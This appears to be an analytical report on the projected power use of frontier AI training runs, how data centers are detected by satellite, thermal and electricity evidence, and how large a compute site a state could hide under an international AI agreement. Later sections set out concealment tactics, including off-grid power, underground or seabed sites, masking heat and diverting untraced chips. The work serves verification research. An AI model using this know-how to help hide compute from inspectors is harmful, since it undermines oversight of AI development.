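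Researchers disagree most about electricity. EPRI doubted that 10 GW training runs would be feasible by 2030 even if developers spread them over several sites, though neither it nor Epoch AI modeled the limits on power supply in detail. Ostrovsky notes that the largest U.S. power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW, but he thinks the country will probably meet the demand because electricity costs little compared with chips and companies can build gas turbines quickly. He adds that the existing grid could supply another 76 GW if data centers cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, by partly shutting down at peak times. He acknowledges that this is hard, since training needs steady power. Epoch AI argued in a December 2025 newsletter that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. The blocked pipeline in New Mexico supports the skeptics' view, as does the trouble Microsoft's partner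 Nebius has had getting a permit for a 400 MW gas plant in New Jersey.

### Why it could draw more

Some companies expect much faster growth than EPRI does. In 2025 Anthropic predicted that frontier training would need a network of data centers drawing 5 GW by 2027, more than twice EPRI's high figure for the start of 2028. EPRI noted that Anthropic had offered no concrete plan for building the network. Anthropic also had a reason to choose a high number, because it made the prediction in its AI policy recommendations to the US government.

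Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal forecast has its data center capacity rising from 1.9 GW in 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, the example Epoch AI uses, capacity would grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, and EPRI's range for the start of 2028 would be 7–16% of OpenAI's total. OpenAI could put more than 16% into one run if it thought the result was worth it.

Better algorithms may also fail to reduce power demand. EPRI reports that algorithmic improvements have cut the compute needed for a given result by about two thirds every year over the past decade. Developers used the savings to train stronger models and kept increasing their compute. More efficient chips could have the same effect, and EPRI warns that lower-precision arithmetic might simply lead to larger runs.

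The share of peak speed that chips will sustain is also uncertain. Training typically achieves 30–40%. Larger clusters lose more time to communication between chips, which would lower that share and raise the power needed for the same compute, while better engineering would have the opposite effect.

### Power at one site and power for the whole run

Changes in compute, chip efficiency and run length affect the total power a training run draws, as do shortages of money or chips. If the run stays at one site, the power drawn there changes in proportion.

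Spreading a run over several sites reduces the power needed at each one but leaves the total about the same, or slightly higher if communication delays waste some of the chips' time. In October 2025 Epoch AI described how developers could divide a 10 GW run among a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometers, or about 0.8 GW each, but it expected them to build multi-gigawatt sites first. According to EPRI, they may do so because companies have not yet run out of places with large grid connections and because distant sites need extensive new fiber-optic cables between them. A state could also link several hidden sites, though each one would add to the risk of discovery.

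A local power shortage mostly limits the size of a single site, since a developer that cannot get 5 GW in one place may still get 1 GW in each of five, while a national shortage limits the whole run. A shift toward reinforcement learning could affect both site and total power, because total power may grow more slowly and, as EPRI suggests, the different hardware it uses might make the work easier to spread across sites.

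Growth in inference does not directly change how much power a training run draws. It increases a company's total power needs and may fill part of a site built for training, but operators can serve users from many small locations. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's Stargate sites in the United States would together exceed 9 GW by 2029, up from 0.3 GW operating in April 2026. The largest training run may use only a fraction of that total.

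### Projected power by year

The table projects growth from EPRI's 80 MW by a factor of 2.2, 2.6 or 2.9 a year. The last column gives the largest single site that is operating or that Epoch AI expects to open, converted to facility power. Through the start of 2028, even a run at the high projection fits on one site. By 2029 such a run would need about twice the power of the largest site now under construction, and by 2030 even a run at the low projection would need more power than that site has. Developers would then have to split the run across sites or build a larger site than any they have started.

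The lower half of the range is more likely for 2029 and 2030. The record for a single site is on course to grow more slowly than before, chip output is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, and the high projection requires nearly half a trillion dollars of equipment for one run. Power could also fall below the low projection if developers decide that larger runs are no longer worth the money.

| Start of year | Low | Middle | High | Largest single site |
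|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 180 MW | 210 MW | 230 MW | 750 MW (New Carlisle) |
| 2027 | 390 MW | 540 MW | 670 MW | 1,700 MW (Colossus 2) |
| 2028 | 850 MW | 1,400 MW | 1,950 MW | 2,100 MW (Colossus 2) |
| 2029 | 1,900 MW | 3,700 MW | 5,700 MW | 2,700 MW (Fairwater) |
| 2030 | 4,100 MW | 9,500 MW | 16,400 MW | 2,700 MW, unless a company builds a larger one |

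## How small a data center can outside observers find when no one is hiding it?

Observers can recognize an undisguised data center of about 10 MW in a satellite image if they already have an image of the right place. Searching a whole country for an unknown site is harder, and the best public search works less well below about 100 MW. A site built openly for one of today's frontier training runs, which may draw 300 to 900 MW, is well above both sizes.

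### A test on satellite images

The 10 MW figure comes from Data Center Classifier, a program that AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer released in 2025 to identify which satellite images show a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it detected every site in the sample above 10 MW and none below. Only four sites were below 10 MW, at 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a small university cluster.

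Four misses are too few to show that small data centers are undetectable. A program that caught half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The sample also has nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program could start to fail anywhere in that range.

The perfect score above 10 MW is stronger evidence if it covers more sites, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many there were. A program that misses one site in ten would have a 12% chance of finding all of them if there were 20, and about a 0.5% chance if there were 50.

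They do not give the rate of false alarms either. A low rate hardly matters when an analyst is checking a hundred images, but it can make a search of a whole country impractical. For example, a program that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary buildings would produce 10,000 false leads in a search of a million, perhaps to find one or two undeclared data centers.

Results in a real search are also likely to be worse because test samples can include only data centers that somebody has already located, and those are probably easier to recognize than the ones nobody has noticed.

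Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW figure rests on this single analysis. They argue that one study is enough to show that detection is possible at that size, but that observers who tried harder might find smaller sites. Intelligence agencies, which have found secret nuclear plants, may have unpublished methods.

### Why cooling equipment stands out at 10 MW

Detection should also get harder somewhere below 10 MW, because smaller sites use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings. Cooling towers and large water-cooled chiller plants are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes, using their rounded figure of 1 MW per 1,000 H100e.

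| Computing | Heat | Typical cooling equipment | How common it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | A group of tall cooling towers on the ground, or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Unusual beside a building of 2,000 square meters |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or on a concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices have them |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Outdoor condensers beside a 12-meter container | 43% of US commercial buildings have similar units |

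Only 3% of smaller US commercial buildings use cooling towers, but there are several million such buildings, so that is more than 100,000 buildings. A cooling tower on a small building is therefore weak evidence of a data center by itself. A cooling plant far too big for its building is a better clue, since an ordinary small building has a compact unit on its roof.

At 1 MW, the cooling equipment is no longer out of proportion to the building. Air-cooled chillers are long boxes that each typically provide a few hundred tons of cooling (300 tons is about 1 MW), so one or two can cool 1,000 H100e. Central chillers of all kinds serve 3% of US commercial buildings, but these buildings contain 19% of the floor space. Side photographs from aircraft or drones could resolve some doubtful cases, but they too show only the outside of the building.

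Because observers detect data centers by their heat, the detection threshold stays at about 10 MW as chips improve. At the efficiency Epoch AI expects from Meta's Hyperion site in 2028, a 10 MW site would support about 19,000 H100e, at least twice as many as today.

### What electricity records add

A utility can easily find customers with a steady load of 10 MW, but these would also include smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and university campuses. They would include many of the 137 known American cryptocurrency mines too, since the mines' capacity averages 75 MW. At 0.1 MW, a data center's load looks like that of millions of American businesses that run refrigerators or stay open all night.

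Electricity records are more useful alongside satellite images because the two can fail for different reasons. The records may show that a building that looks like a warehouse uses far too much electricity for one, or that a building with suspicious equipment on its roof uses very little. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the combination to narrow the list of candidates more than either method alone.

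A meter that takes frequent readings would reveal more than a utility's billing records. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so the site's power rises and falls with each round. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a program that tracks this rhythm as it drifts. On simulated data, with no attempt to hide the training, it detected at least 96% of training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The program needs at least two power readings per second, so inspectors would have to install a suitable meter at a site they had already found. The simulation only tested whether the program could distinguish training from inference, so a steady industrial load might be easier or harder to rule out.

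Other signals are of little help in a search. Compressors and fans make the ground vibrate, and computers give off electromagnetic emissions, but detecting either takes sensors near the site. Koopmanschap and Barten regard these signals as ways to confirm a suspicion. Internet traffic is a weak clue because a training run's heavy traffic stays on the internal network, and only occasional downloads and uploads pass between the site and the internet.

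### How Epoch AI finds sites

Epoch AI's database is the best public evidence on how outsiders find data centers, as opposed to recognizing one in an image. Its researchers rarely start with images. They collect leads from company announcements, news reports, social media and commercial databases, then look for the site in overhead images.

The *New York Times* reported that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. Epoch AI's researchers searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, found large new buildings, and confirmed them by comparison with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Without the news report, they would have had no particular reason to examine that county. But close study of one area can also turn up unexpected sites. While searching for part of Meta's Prometheus in New Albany, Ohio, the researchers found an Amazon site and a Microsoft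 site.

Permits provide much of the detail. American data centers normally need an air quality permit because their diesel backup generators pollute the air, and the permit documents may give the number and size of the generators, the address and the owner. According to Site Selection's *Investor Watch* (2025), Business Insider reporters mapped the country's data centers by requesting these permit applications. Some local governments do not put permits online, and practice varies even more between countries. A state hiding a data center could choose not to publish its permits.

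By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI's estimate for November 2025 was 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Some of the increase must come from a wider search and some from the opening of very large campuses that are easy to document.

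Epoch AI has never tried to find much of the other 54%, so that share is not a failure rate. It prioritizes the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. But it acknowledges that some data centers are too obscure to appear in news, rumors or existing databases, and that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of AI computing.

It is easier to find out who owns AI chips than where they are. In the data Koopmanschap and Barten used, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, but it had located only 15% of them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

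### Estimating a site's power from above

Once Epoch AI has found a site, it counts the cooling equipment and estimates the power from this formula:

IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system also has to remove. To estimate each unit's capacity, Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of products and found that capacity depends closely on features visible from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area. An analyst usually needs an image with pixels of 30 cm or less to count the fans.

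The formula also shows roughly how little cooling equipment a small site needs. The cooling towers at Google's building in Omaha can remove about 15 MW of heat per fan, so one such fan would be enough for a 10 MW site. So would a row of about ten 1 MW air-cooled chillers. An analyst studying the building would notice either one, but could easily overlook it in images of a whole province.

Epoch AI's estimates are good but probably less accurate than its tests suggest. Based on product specifications, a cooling unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. The estimates were almost exact in the two cases where Epoch AI learned the actual cooling capacity. In other cases, it could only compare them with another estimate, such as one based on the number of chips, and they were 77% to 118% of that figure. But Epoch AI had adjusted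 its model to fit these same comparisons, so errors at new sites could be larger.

Mistaking one kind of equipment for another causes much bigger errors. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI therefore checks its estimates against other evidence where it can. For each building at Abilene, it had six estimates of facility power, based on evidence such as substations, gas turbines, cooling equipment and company statements. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

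### Two sites in detail

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* covers only data centers of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may sit inside existing buildings and lack the features that analysts look for. Its two case studies are a site under construction in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus in Memphis. The imagery analyst who wrote them had also worked on Epoch AI's database.

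Khazna, an Emirati data center company, announced the Ajman project on October 15, 2024, with 20 halls of 5 MW each on a footprint of 100,000 square meters. A free image from the day before, with pixels ten meters wide, shows the outline of the site and disturbed earth. Later images were a better guide to progress than the company's statements. Khazna claimed in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel still looked unfinished in August. The company first promised that the site would operate by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 for the first phase.

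An earlier image of the Ajman site, taken on May 3, 2024, five months before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units next to a housing development. Nothing in it pointed to a data center. Crews install the cooling equipment and substations that distinguish a data center only after they have cleared the land, laid foundations, put up steel and added the roof and walls. The foundations can sometimes show how many rows of racks a hall will hold, but only to an analyst who already suspects what the building is for. An observer could therefore have a good image of a site for a year or more before recognizing it as a data center.

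At Colossus, the analyst could identify the main building, three substations, gas turbines, backup generators, cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. The local utility had published the capacity of two substations. The third was similar in size, so the analyst estimated its capacity at about 150 MW, which matched the utility's later announcement. The cooling equipment alone gave a much wider range of 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

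The gas turbines at Colossus attracted the most attention. In the spring of 2025, photographs taken from a plane showed 35 of them, though xAI had sought permits for only 15. xAI began removing the extra ones after residents complained. The analyst thinks satellite images would also have been good enough to count the turbines.

In both cases the analyst knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists concluded that satellite images work well for following construction but poorly for finding data centers from scratch, even very large ones, because the buildings may look too generic. It described automated detection as "primarily conceptual at present", mainly because a program would need many training images and would have to distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings. Clymer's classifier is an early attempt at automated detection, but a test with four small sites is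 not enough to show whether the approach works.

Cost is a smaller obstacle for a government than for a research institute. Commercial images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so one set covering all of China, about 9.6 million square kilometers, would cost around $140 million at the lowest price. Free images with ten-meter pixels also cover large areas. The outline of Ajman fills about 1,000 of those pixels, while a building of 2,000 square meters, enough for 10,000 H100e, fills 20. Twenty pixels might show that something new had appeared, but not what it was.

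### Thermal images from space

Ordinary satellite images show whether a data center exists but give little evidence of whether it is running. Thermal cameras can also show whether equipment is working, because they record the heat that surfaces give off. SatVu (2025), a British company that sells thermal satellite images, released one with 3.5-meter pixels that shows heat from the cooling systems and substations of a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas. In March 2026, the company launched a second satellite, HotSat-2, with the same resolution, which the Federation of American Scientists considers unusually fine for a thermal satellite.

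A thermal pixel of that size covers more than a hundred times the area of a 30 cm pixel in an ordinary image, so an analyst can tell which building or row of chillers is hot but cannot count the fans. A shipping container with 100 H100e would be about three pixels long and less than one pixel wide.

These thermal images mainly help establish when a site starts up. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that the change from construction to operation is often visible days or weeks before any announcement. DataCentreNews UK reports that the cameras work by day and night, and that SatVu's planned satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day. Clouds block the infrared light that the cameras record, although SatVu advertises monitoring regardless of weather.

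Thermal images can also show that a finished building is idle. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a 50 MW unit at the Vineland data center campus with a reported startup date of October 2025. Its cooling equipment was in place by March 2026, but thermal images from a drone showed it was not operating.

All of this evidence comes from companies with images or monitoring to sell, and they pointed their cameras at sites they already knew. An observer who saw only the thermal image of Rockdale could not tell whether the site was a bitcoin mine or an AI data center, because the two release the same amount of heat at the same power.

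### How many similar sites there are

Recognizing a building as a data center helps observers less when there are more data centers. In July 2023, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated with 70% confidence that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW. They put the number above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000. They did not estimate the number above 1 MW, which must lie between the two. Koopmanschap and Barten, who rely on these figures, note that the count above 10 MW is probably too low because it misses many companies' private data centers and many Chinese sites.

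The estimate is now more than three years old and predates most of the AI building boom, but Epoch AI's data can be used to update it roughly. The sites Epoch AI covers have 46% of the world's AI computing and 15.7 GW of IT power. If the rest uses power at the same rate, it draws about 18 GW more, which would be about 370 more data centers at an average of 50 MW each. That average is a guess, and Epoch AI's confidence interval is wide enough that the number could be anywhere from about 80 to 730. Even so, there could now be several hundred AI data centers above 10 MW, which is within the range that Pilz and Heim gave for data centers of every kind.

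The number of sites is still rising quickly. At recent rates of growth in chip sales and efficiency, the electricity needed to run newly sold chips grows by a factor of about 1.8 a year. Much of that electricity goes to huge campuses, which add little to the number of sites, but smaller sites are becoming more common too.

An inspector could narrow the candidates by crossing off every declared site, but the Federation of American Scientists found no comprehensive public database of data center locations. Existing directories vary in completeness and accuracy.

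Software could help decide which of the remaining sites to check first. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) describes a program trained on public records of data centers' infrastructure to pick out the ones that probably serve AI. Few owners disclose what their sites do, so the researchers treated sites with no evidence of AI as unknown rather than as non-AI. In a test on companies left out of the training data, the sites the program selected had public evidence of AI work more often than average. The researchers used the results as a screen, not as proof, and the program works only on data centers that already appear in public records.

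## How large a site could a state keep hidden if it tried?

Three of the four published estimates of the concealment limit center on 100,000 H100e. With today's chips, a site of that size needs about 105 to 170 MW of facility power. That is close to what the Grok 3 run drew and at least ten times the 10 MW at which observers reliably recognize an undisguised data center. Nobody has measured the limit, so the estimates combine calculations of what a large site needs with judgments about how well a state could disguise it, and they depend more on the judgments.

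### The published estimates

Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of 100,000 H100e would be difficult to conceal, but they conclude that observers cannot rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. They rate satellites and aircraft as effective at both 10,000 and 100,000 H100e when nobody is hiding the site. When somebody is, they rate satellites, aircraft and electricity records as only partly effective at 100,000 and ineffective at 10,000. The ratings for concealed sites are their own judgment, and they consider the effect of concealment very uncertain.

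Scher and Thiergart calculate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, and compare this with the output of nuclear reactors on warships. The United States has at least 100 naval reactors, whose electrical output ranges from tens of megawatts to the low hundreds. A state with that technology could in principle power a large site without the public grid. Scher and Thiergart think that secretly setting up hundreds of megawatts for a training run spread over several sites would take real effort but is feasible.

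The 130 MW figure covers only the IT equipment, so cooling and losses would bring the total to about 150 to 180 MW. Warships show that a compact power plant of the right size can exist, but they are weak evidence that a state could build one in secret, because navies do not hide which ships have reactors.

Teague and colleagues examined in detail a hidden data center of 100,000 H100e on the seabed. They estimated that it would need 150 to 200 MW, with the higher figure allowing for chips newer than the H100. They found that a rich and determined state could technically build one, but thought a site on land would be easier to hide.

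*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. A supplement on secret projects estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could acquire 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The group has 80% confidence in that range, which assumes that both countries act competently.

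In one branch of the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25% of the 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. That much computing would need 530 to 830 MW at today's efficiency, or roughly 260 to 310 MW with the chips Epoch AI expects at Meta's Hyperion site in 2028. The group thinks the other side would very likely discover a project of this size. It is more confident that no secret project would survive until 2040, when the scenario assumes much better lie detectors and better ways to check AI work without exposing secrets. The project could be spread over several sites, so 500,000 H100e is not an estimate for a single site.

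In a podcast summary of the same scenario, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centers that a state could declare. The remaining 1% falls within the supplement's range but doesn't independently support it, because both figures come from the same scenario.

| Source | Size considered | Facility power with today's chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten | 10,000–100,000 H100e | 10–170 MW | Judgment about each search method |
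| Scher and Thiergart | 100,000 H100s | 150–180 MW | Calculated power draw, and a judgment that a state could hide the supply |
| Teague and colleagues | 100,000 H100e on the seabed | 150–200 MW | Calculated power, heat and noise, and a judgment that construction would probably expose the site |
| AI Futures Project | 500,000 H100e, possibly at several sites | 530–830 MW | Assumption in a scenario, informed by estimates of chip diversion |

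### How many chips could go missing

A hidden site needs chips that other states have lost track of, so the number of such chips roughly limits its size. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the 4.5 million leading AI chips that Epoch AI had not traced to a specific company. Of these, 1.12 million are in China and about 3.4 million belong to a mix of small companies and unknown owners. They expect investigators could trace many of these chips, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

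Suppose one state held all of these chips at one site, and each was as fast as an H100. At 600 to 950 H100e per megawatt, the site would draw:

1,000,000 ÷ 950 = about 1,050 MW

1,000,000 ÷ 600 = about 1,670 MW

That is close to the facility power of Colossus 2. A site of 100,000 H100e would need only a tenth of the missing chips, so the number of chips does not rule out a site that size.

The step from 4.5 million to one million is a judgment. If investigators could trace none of the remaining chips, the ceiling would be 4.7 to 7.5 GW. The ceiling is also unrealistically high because it assumes a single government has collected every untraced chip in the world.

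Data on chip smuggling provide a partial check. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, in violation of US export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing and would fill a site of 700 to 1,100 MW. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these chips. The smuggled chips probably went to many buyers for ordinary business use, so a government would have to collect them from their owners to build one large site.

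A state could also use chips whose owners are known, because knowing that a company bought 200,000 chips does not show where they are. A company working with its government could declare most of its chips and move the rest to a hidden site. Inspectors could catch this by comparing purchase records with the chips they count, but only if the records were accurate and covered chips bought before the agreement. Without that check, a state could hide more than the missing million chips.

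The number of untraced chips will probably grow too. Sales of AI computing have been growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, so if about 5% continues to go untraced, the untraced amount will more than double every year.

### What becomes harder to disguise as a site grows

Most of what a site needs grows in proportion to its power. The table gives approximate quantities at three sizes, assuming that diesel generators convert 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity, that a road tanker holds 25 tonnes, and that the site costs $30 billion per gigawatt including chips, which is Epoch AI's estimate.

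| Requirement | 10 MW | 100 MW | 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel per day, if the site generates its own power | 50 tonnes (2 tankers) | 500 tonnes (20 tankers) | 5,000 tonnes (200 tankers) |
| Cooling water, if it warms by 10 °C | 0.24 m³ per second | 2.4 m³ per second | 24 m³ per second |
| Floor space for the computers | 2,000 m² | 20,000 m² | 200,000 m² |
| Cost | $0.3 billion | $3 billion | $30 billion |

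**Power supply.** A site on the public grid appears in the utility's records, though the state may control the utility. Koopmanschap and Barten consider off-grid generation a relatively straightforward way to avoid those records at any size. However, the fuel deliveries could reveal the site. Two tankers a day would attract little attention, twenty would need an explanation, and 200 would be impractical without a railway or a pipeline. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists putting a data center inside a power plant as one way a state could evade energy monitoring. The plant would then deliver less electricity than its fuel use implies. A 1 GW plant might divert 100 MW without looking odd, but not most of its output. Power therefore becomes hard to disguise at around 100 MW for a site that burns its own fuel, and at several hundred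 megawatts for one beside a large power plant.

**Heat.** Warming a kilogram of water by 10 °C takes about 41,900 joules, and a 100 MW site releases 100 million joules every second. The water must therefore flow at:

100,000,000 ÷ 41,900 = about 2,400 kg per second, or 2.4 m³ per second

That flow would fill an Olympic swimming pool in about 17 minutes. A 1 GW site would need 24 m³ per second, the flow of a small river. A site could use about one-sixtieth as much water by evaporating it, but cooling towers have to release the vapor outdoors.

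Air carries far less heat than the same volume of water. A 100 MW site cooled by air that warms by 10 °C would need about 8,300 m³ of air per second. Air moving at 10 meters per second through a tunnel with a cross-section of 100 m² would remove only about 12 MW. An underground site much larger than that would need water, which would have to be discharged somewhere. Generating electricity on site would add more heat, since diesel generators with 40% efficiency release another 150 MW of heat for every 100 MW of electricity.

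How easily a state could hide the heat depends on where it goes. A 100 MW site would warm a river flowing at 240 m³ per second by 0.1 °C, and a 1 GW site would warm it by 1 °C. A 1 GW nuclear plant already releases about 2 GW of waste heat, so a 100 MW data center next to it would add only 5%. A state may therefore be able to pass off the heat from a 100 MW site as something else in a few suitable places, but the heat from a 1 GW site would be obvious almost anywhere.

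A 100 MW site is no larger than many factories and warehouses. The computers need about two hectares of floor, and the whole 100 MW Ajman site covers ten hectares. An ordinary shell could disguise the building, at least until crews installed the cooling and electrical equipment. A 1 GW site would cover perhaps 20 to 100 hectares.

Building underground avoids the large shell but produces a lot of rock. Digging two hectares of rooms with six-meter ceilings would mean removing 120,000 m³, enough to cover a soccer field to a depth of 17 meters. At 1 GW, it would be 1.2 million m³. Scher and Thiergart note that states already use geophysical methods to detect tunneling, but that these methods cannot distinguish a data center from other underground construction. Teague and colleagues point out that a mine could explain the digging. Construction becomes hard to explain at several hundred megawatts,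 although this is a judgment, not a calculated limit.

**Deliveries.** The computers are compact, and at 100 kW or more per rack, a 100 MW site would hold at most about 700 racks. The cooling and electrical equipment is bulkier, and the site might need about a hundred 1 MW chillers and large transformers. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for sudden increases in chip imports and for unusual payments. Baker and colleagues suggest checking suppliers' records, because data centers use many specialized parts. Shell companies, older chips and domestic production could defeat some of these checks. A government could probably hide $3 billion of spending over several years more easily than $30 billion, so deliveries would also be harder to hide for a 1 GW site than for a 100 MW one.

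A larger site needs more builders and technicians, but a training run needs researchers and engineers at any size, so the number of people who know about a site does not rise in proportion to its power. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors in OpenAI's published credits for GPT-4, 529 in Meta's for Llama 3, and 1,254 in Google DeepMind's for Gemini. These lists probably leave out data center workers and suppliers. Staff are therefore a serious risk to secrecy at 100 MW and possibly at 10 MW, but they do not suddenly become hard to hide at any particular size.

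### A data center on the seabed

The most detailed published analysis of a hidden site is Teague and colleagues' study of underwater data centers, which are sealed capsules on the seabed with cables to the shore for power and data. Microsoft's Project Natick ran 864 servers in one capsule off Scotland for two years, using 240 kW. The Chinese company Highlander opened a site off Shanghai in 2026 that was drawing 2.3 MW in May, though it is not completely submerged. A site with 100,000 H100e would need about 65 to 85 times as much power as Highlander's. Teague and colleagues estimate that it would consist of 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares.

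Repairs would be a much harder problem for an undersea data center than power, which submarine cables already carry by the gigawatt, or cooling, which seawater provides. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would stop every half hour. Software can restart many interrupted runs, but technicians often have to unplug, clean or replace the optical connections between machines. Servers in Microsoft's undersea capsule failed only an eighth as often as similar ones on land, but the dry nitrogen inside would not prevent optical failures. A state would need a great deal of spare equipment or frequent visits by ships.

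Teague and colleagues calculated whether satellites could see the warm water. In one extreme case, the site releases 200 MW into a current 100 meters wide and 10 meters deep, and they ask how fast the current must flow to keep the warming to 0.3 °C, which natural variation would hide:

200 MW ÷ (4.0 × 10^6 J/m³°C × 0.3 °C × 100 m × 10 m) = 0.17 m per second

Coastal currents are usually well above that speed, so satellites would probably miss the site in open water. In a calm lake, where water might move at only 0.005 meters per second, 150 MW would warm the surface by about 0.7 °C, or 2.4 °C in summer when the warm water stays near the top, and satellites could detect that. The calculation is deliberately rough, but the difference between moving and still water is large enough that the conclusion would hold even with considerable error.

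Underwater microphones would help only slightly. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, depending on the local grid, and Teague and colleagues estimate that a sensor would detect the hum from 5 to 20 km away. That would usually put the sensor inside the state's territorial waters, which extend 22 km from shore. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so inspectors would still have to identify the source, probably by sending an underwater vehicle to scan the seabed with sonar.

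The construction work would be much easier to notice. About 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables that such a site needs. Only an estimated 20 to 30 shipyards could make the capsules. Most commercial ships broadcast their position, and analysts already use radar satellites to find ships that have switched off their transmitters. If the state laid the cable before an agreement began, the ships might not attract attention, but repair ships would still have to return to the same place.

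Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it easier to disguise a data center as an ordinary factory or put it in a mine than to hide it on the seabed, because technicians could reach the machines and trucks could bring equipment without attracting much attention. They acknowledge that observers may find these sites more easily once they are running. They compared the land options only briefly, without the calculations they made for the seabed, so their ranking is a judgment. If it is right, we can infer little from an underwater site about the largest site a state could hide on land.

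### Can a state hide the cooling?

Researchers disagree about how useful heat is for detecting a data center. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising because chips produce a lot of heat that is "difficult to mask". Their own table weakens this claim, since it lists ways to evade satellites, including underground sites and pumping heat into a large body of water. Scher and Thiergart think a state could fairly easily hide the extra cooling equipment that AI chips need.

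The argument that cooling cannot be hidden is strongest when observers already suspect a particular site, because the heat has to leave it and a sensor pointed at the outlet of a 100 MW site would usually detect it. Koopmanschap and Barten address the harder problem of whether observers who have found no hidden site can conclude that none exists. Even a very good search may have missed a site or mistaken it for a factory.

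A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much a failed search should reassure a rival. Suppose it believes there is a 10% chance that a hidden site exists, and its search would find such a site 80% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the remaining chance is:

(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) = about 2%

If the search would find a hidden site only half the time, there is still about a 5% chance that one exists after the search finds nothing. To bring that chance below 1%, the search would have to succeed more than 91% of the time. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies has a measured success rate for concealed sites to use in this formula, so a government would have to rely on its own agencies' judgment.

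Both arguments are sound, but they apply best at different sizes. A hidden 1 GW site is implausible because its heat and cooling equipment would be so large that a state would have few places to hide them. At 100 MW or less, many ordinary industrial sites release as much heat, and the main difficulty is deciding which of them to investigate. Investigators therefore cannot use heat to rule out a 50 MW site.

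### Why human sources rank above satellites

Baker and colleagues think that whistleblowers, interviews or intelligence work could each verify compliance alone if fully implemented, but that satellite images and inspections of suspected sites could not. Their test is whether a state could clearly evade a method even when the other side uses it well. For the first three methods, they describe a plausible defense against every evasion tactic they identified. They could not do so for satellite images, because a state can put its data center underground, underwater or inside a building that looks like something else. Hiding a data center can also keep inspectors away, since they need a reason to visit a particular site.

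Hiding a site from satellites can also mean that more people know about it. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds underwater and has to hire one of the few companies with the necessary experience. The company's employees could report the project, or a foreign agency could recruit one of them. Building underground or inside a false factory would not require those specialists, but it would probably still cost more and involve more people than building in the open.

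Even a small chance that any one person talks adds up across a large workforce. Suppose each person has a one in a thousand chance of revealing the site before training ends, and that they act independently. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.999^N, where N is the number of people:

| People who know | Chance that at least one reveals the site |
|---|---|
| 300 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
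| 3,000 | 95% |

If the state chose people who were ten times less likely to talk, 3,000 of them would pose the same 26% risk as the 300 in the table. Real risks are not independent, because the state can watch everyone closely, punish their families or tell most workers a cover story. A builder who thinks he is working on a military warehouse has little to report. But one well-placed source could be enough to reveal what a building is for, which a satellite image often leaves in doubt.

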